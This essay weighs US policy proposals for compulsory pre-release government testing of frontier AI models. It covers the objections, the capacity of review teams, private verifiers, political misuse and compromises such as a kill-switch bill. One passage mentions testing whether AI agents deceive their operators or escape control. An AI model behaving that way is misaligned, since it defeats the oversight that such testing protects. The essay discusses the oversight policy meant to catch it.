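The simplest argument for a law is that no developer could opt out. Schiff (2026) makes this argument about embedded monitors in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, which welcomes the companies' offers but calls for legislation to bind every company. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, similarly argued that voluntary commitments reach only as far as the companies allow.

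Most leading American developers already take part in voluntary testing, which its defenders could cite as a reason not to make it compulsory. But the developer most worth testing may be the one that declines. A law would also let testers insist on a helpful-only model or an extra week, which they currently have to negotiate.

Compulsory testing would also reduce the temptation to skip a test while rivals take theirs. If every developer had to wait 30 days, none would fall behind by cooperating. The delay would hurt some developers more than others, though. A developer with a six-month lead could wait without losing much, but one that expects a better rival model in five weeks could lose most of its best sales period. A foreign developer could also ignore the review and publish its model's weights online, and an American court would have little power over it unless it had business in the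 United States.

Applying the same rules to every developer might matter as much as delaying them all equally. *Check Before Launch*, by the centre-left think tank Third Way, criticises officials for restricting Fable 5 but not OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it considers similarly capable, and for never explaining why they lifted the restrictions. Third Way argues that customers can't trust a clearance that depends on a developer's relationship with the White House.

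Supporters also want someone to have the power to act on a bad result. Hatheway (2026) argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. Findings by CAISI and UK AISI have led to repairs, but a law could also cover findings a developer would rather ignore.

The government can act without a testing law, as it did against Fable 5. The Institute for Law & AI sees that case as a reason to legislate, because officials relied on powers designed for other purposes and gave the company no due process. A statute could specify what evidence officials need, how quickly they must explain their actions, and where the developer can appeal.

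### The objections

Compulsory testing could make companies less candid with testers. Under a strict law, they might bring lawyers to every meeting and hand over only the documents the law requires. The Tony Blair Institute's warning against turning UK AISI into a regulator therefore also applies to compulsory testing.

To keep engineers open with its testers, CAISI could test the model and send its result to another office, which would decide whether to block the release. That would help a little, but engineers would still know where the result was going. Evaluators inside the company, as in the SAFE AI Act, would depend less on what engineers chose to tell them. A developer would also still have a selfish reason to share some of its model's weaknesses, because a free repair before launch is better than a public failure afterwards.

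Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom (2026), argues that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". He favours competing verifiers that can change their methods and could lose their licences if their work is poor. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, in the Washington Examiner, says that nobody yet knows how much testing is enough to call a system safe.

The state of the science supports opponents of compulsory testing. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to get results that are informative outside the settings of the test. But private testers face the same problem as government ones, so it is a better argument against fixed pass marks than against compulsory testing. Congress could require the test and let technical staff update its contents every few months, as several of the proposals' sponsors intend.

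Waiting for better tests may leave people unprotected, but acting early may lock in bad policies. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others (2026), calls this an "evidence dilemma". It recommends the approach of California's main AI safety law, which lets developers design their own precautions but requires them to disclose evidence that public bodies can check. This could produce better evidence for a later law, but only if developers measure the right things.

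Few people understand frontier models, and even fewer also have the security clearance to test them for weapons risks. Gottheimer argues that the government should therefore do the testing, because most private testers lack clearances. But the NSA or CAISI would also have to recruit these experts, and AI developers pay better.

A rough calculation shows how a shortage could undermine a deadline. Suppose five developers each submit four models a year at random times, and each review keeps one government team busy for 30 days. Two teams have enough time for 24 reviews a year, which seems plenty for 20 models. But some models will arrive close together. If a review that can't start at once misses its deadline and the model goes out untested, the standard formula for busy telephone lines gives these results:

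| Review teams | Models that arrive when every team is busy |
|---|---|
| 2 | 34% |
| 3 | 16% |
| 4 | 6% |

A 30-day extension would help because testers could still finish a late review. Real release dates are probably less evenly spread than in this example, because companies often respond to each other's launches. Anthropic and OpenAI released three models between them on 22 September 2026. A developer could also submit a model when it knew the testers were busy. A law that allows models to be released when their reviews are late therefore needs to fund spare testing teams that will sometimes have little to do.

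Supporters of private verifiers think a market for them would develop. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* expects former AI engineers, insurance specialists and staff from government institutes to set up or join verification firms. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no such market exists yet, so the government should do the checking first and gradually hand it over to private firms. The Institute for Security and Technology says that because there are only about five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent.

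The weak point of the private model is independence, since a developer would usually choose and pay its verifier. California assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan raises this conflict of interest in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Anthropic's draft would forbid payments that depend on the result, but a verifier would still want the developer's business next year. Most of that pressure would disappear if an official assigned verifiers from a common pool funded by a levy on all developers.

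Government experts and outside groups could also divide the testing. An aide explaining Senator Maria Cantwell's framework for AI law suggested that government experts test whether models can help with nuclear and biological weapons, while outside groups test whether agents deceive their operators or escape, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). This would reserve the scarcest experts for tests that require secret knowledge.

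A government with the legal power to block a model could use it to punish the developer for political reasons. Under the MONITOR Act, an administration that disliked a company might only have to withhold approval, because delay alone could seriously damage the company. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

The strongest reply is that an administration can already hurt a company it dislikes, and with fewer rules to stop it. A law would make such misuse harder if it required written reasons, a short deadline and a quick appeal, but easier if it set a vague standard with no appeal, because courts tend to defer more to officials when Congress has clearly given them the power.

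### Compromises between voluntary and compulsory testing

A strong law is unlikely to pass while Trump can veto it. From January 2027 Democrats will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House (Wiblin, *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). Even if all Democrats voted together, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Bills that haven't passed by 3 January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

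A compromise might therefore have a better chance of becoming law. Warner's bill and OpenAI's plan would both require developers to give the government access to their models for testing, but would let developers decide whether to release them. Developers could no longer opt out of testing, and officials would not have to make the hardest decision, whether to allow a release. The test could still influence that decision, especially if the law required a short public summary, because a company that ignored a written warning would look bad in court.

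Another option is to let the government act in an emergency without requiring a test first. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order an AI system slowed or shut down, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing and only systems offered to third parties, so it might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack. Officials who had never tested the model would also have to judge it during a crisis.

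Congress could instead reward developers that volunteer, for example with legal protection like that offered to pilots. NASA collects confidential safety reports from pilots, and the US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. An AI law could waive fines for a weakness that a developer showed to testers and promptly fixed. Hiding the weakness would then be riskier than disclosing it, which would answer part of the objection about candour.

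Protection from lawsuits would be a bigger and more dangerous reward. An early version of California's law on verification organisations would have given developers of certified models a defence against some injury claims. A developer with that defence has less reason to fix a danger the certifier missed. The Institute for Security and Technology says that liability for severe harms, with no blanket protection, is what gives OpenAI's other proposals force. A narrower law could protect a developer only for the risks that testers examined, and only if the developer released the version they tested.

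Faster approval would work only if review were compulsory, since there would otherwise be no required review to shorten. For example, a developer that let testers study checkpoints for three months might face a final review of 10 days instead of 30. This would save the developer 20 days, about a sixth of the four months in which a frontier model may earn back much of its cost. Testers would also have far more time with the model overall than a 30-day review would give them, though they would still need to repeat important tests on the final version in case the last weeks of training had changed it.

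The mildest proposal, a draft from the House Science Committee (2026), would write the voluntary system into law. It would require the head of CAISI to set up a process for voluntary agreements to develop or evaluate covered models. Developers, including Meta, could still decline to sign.
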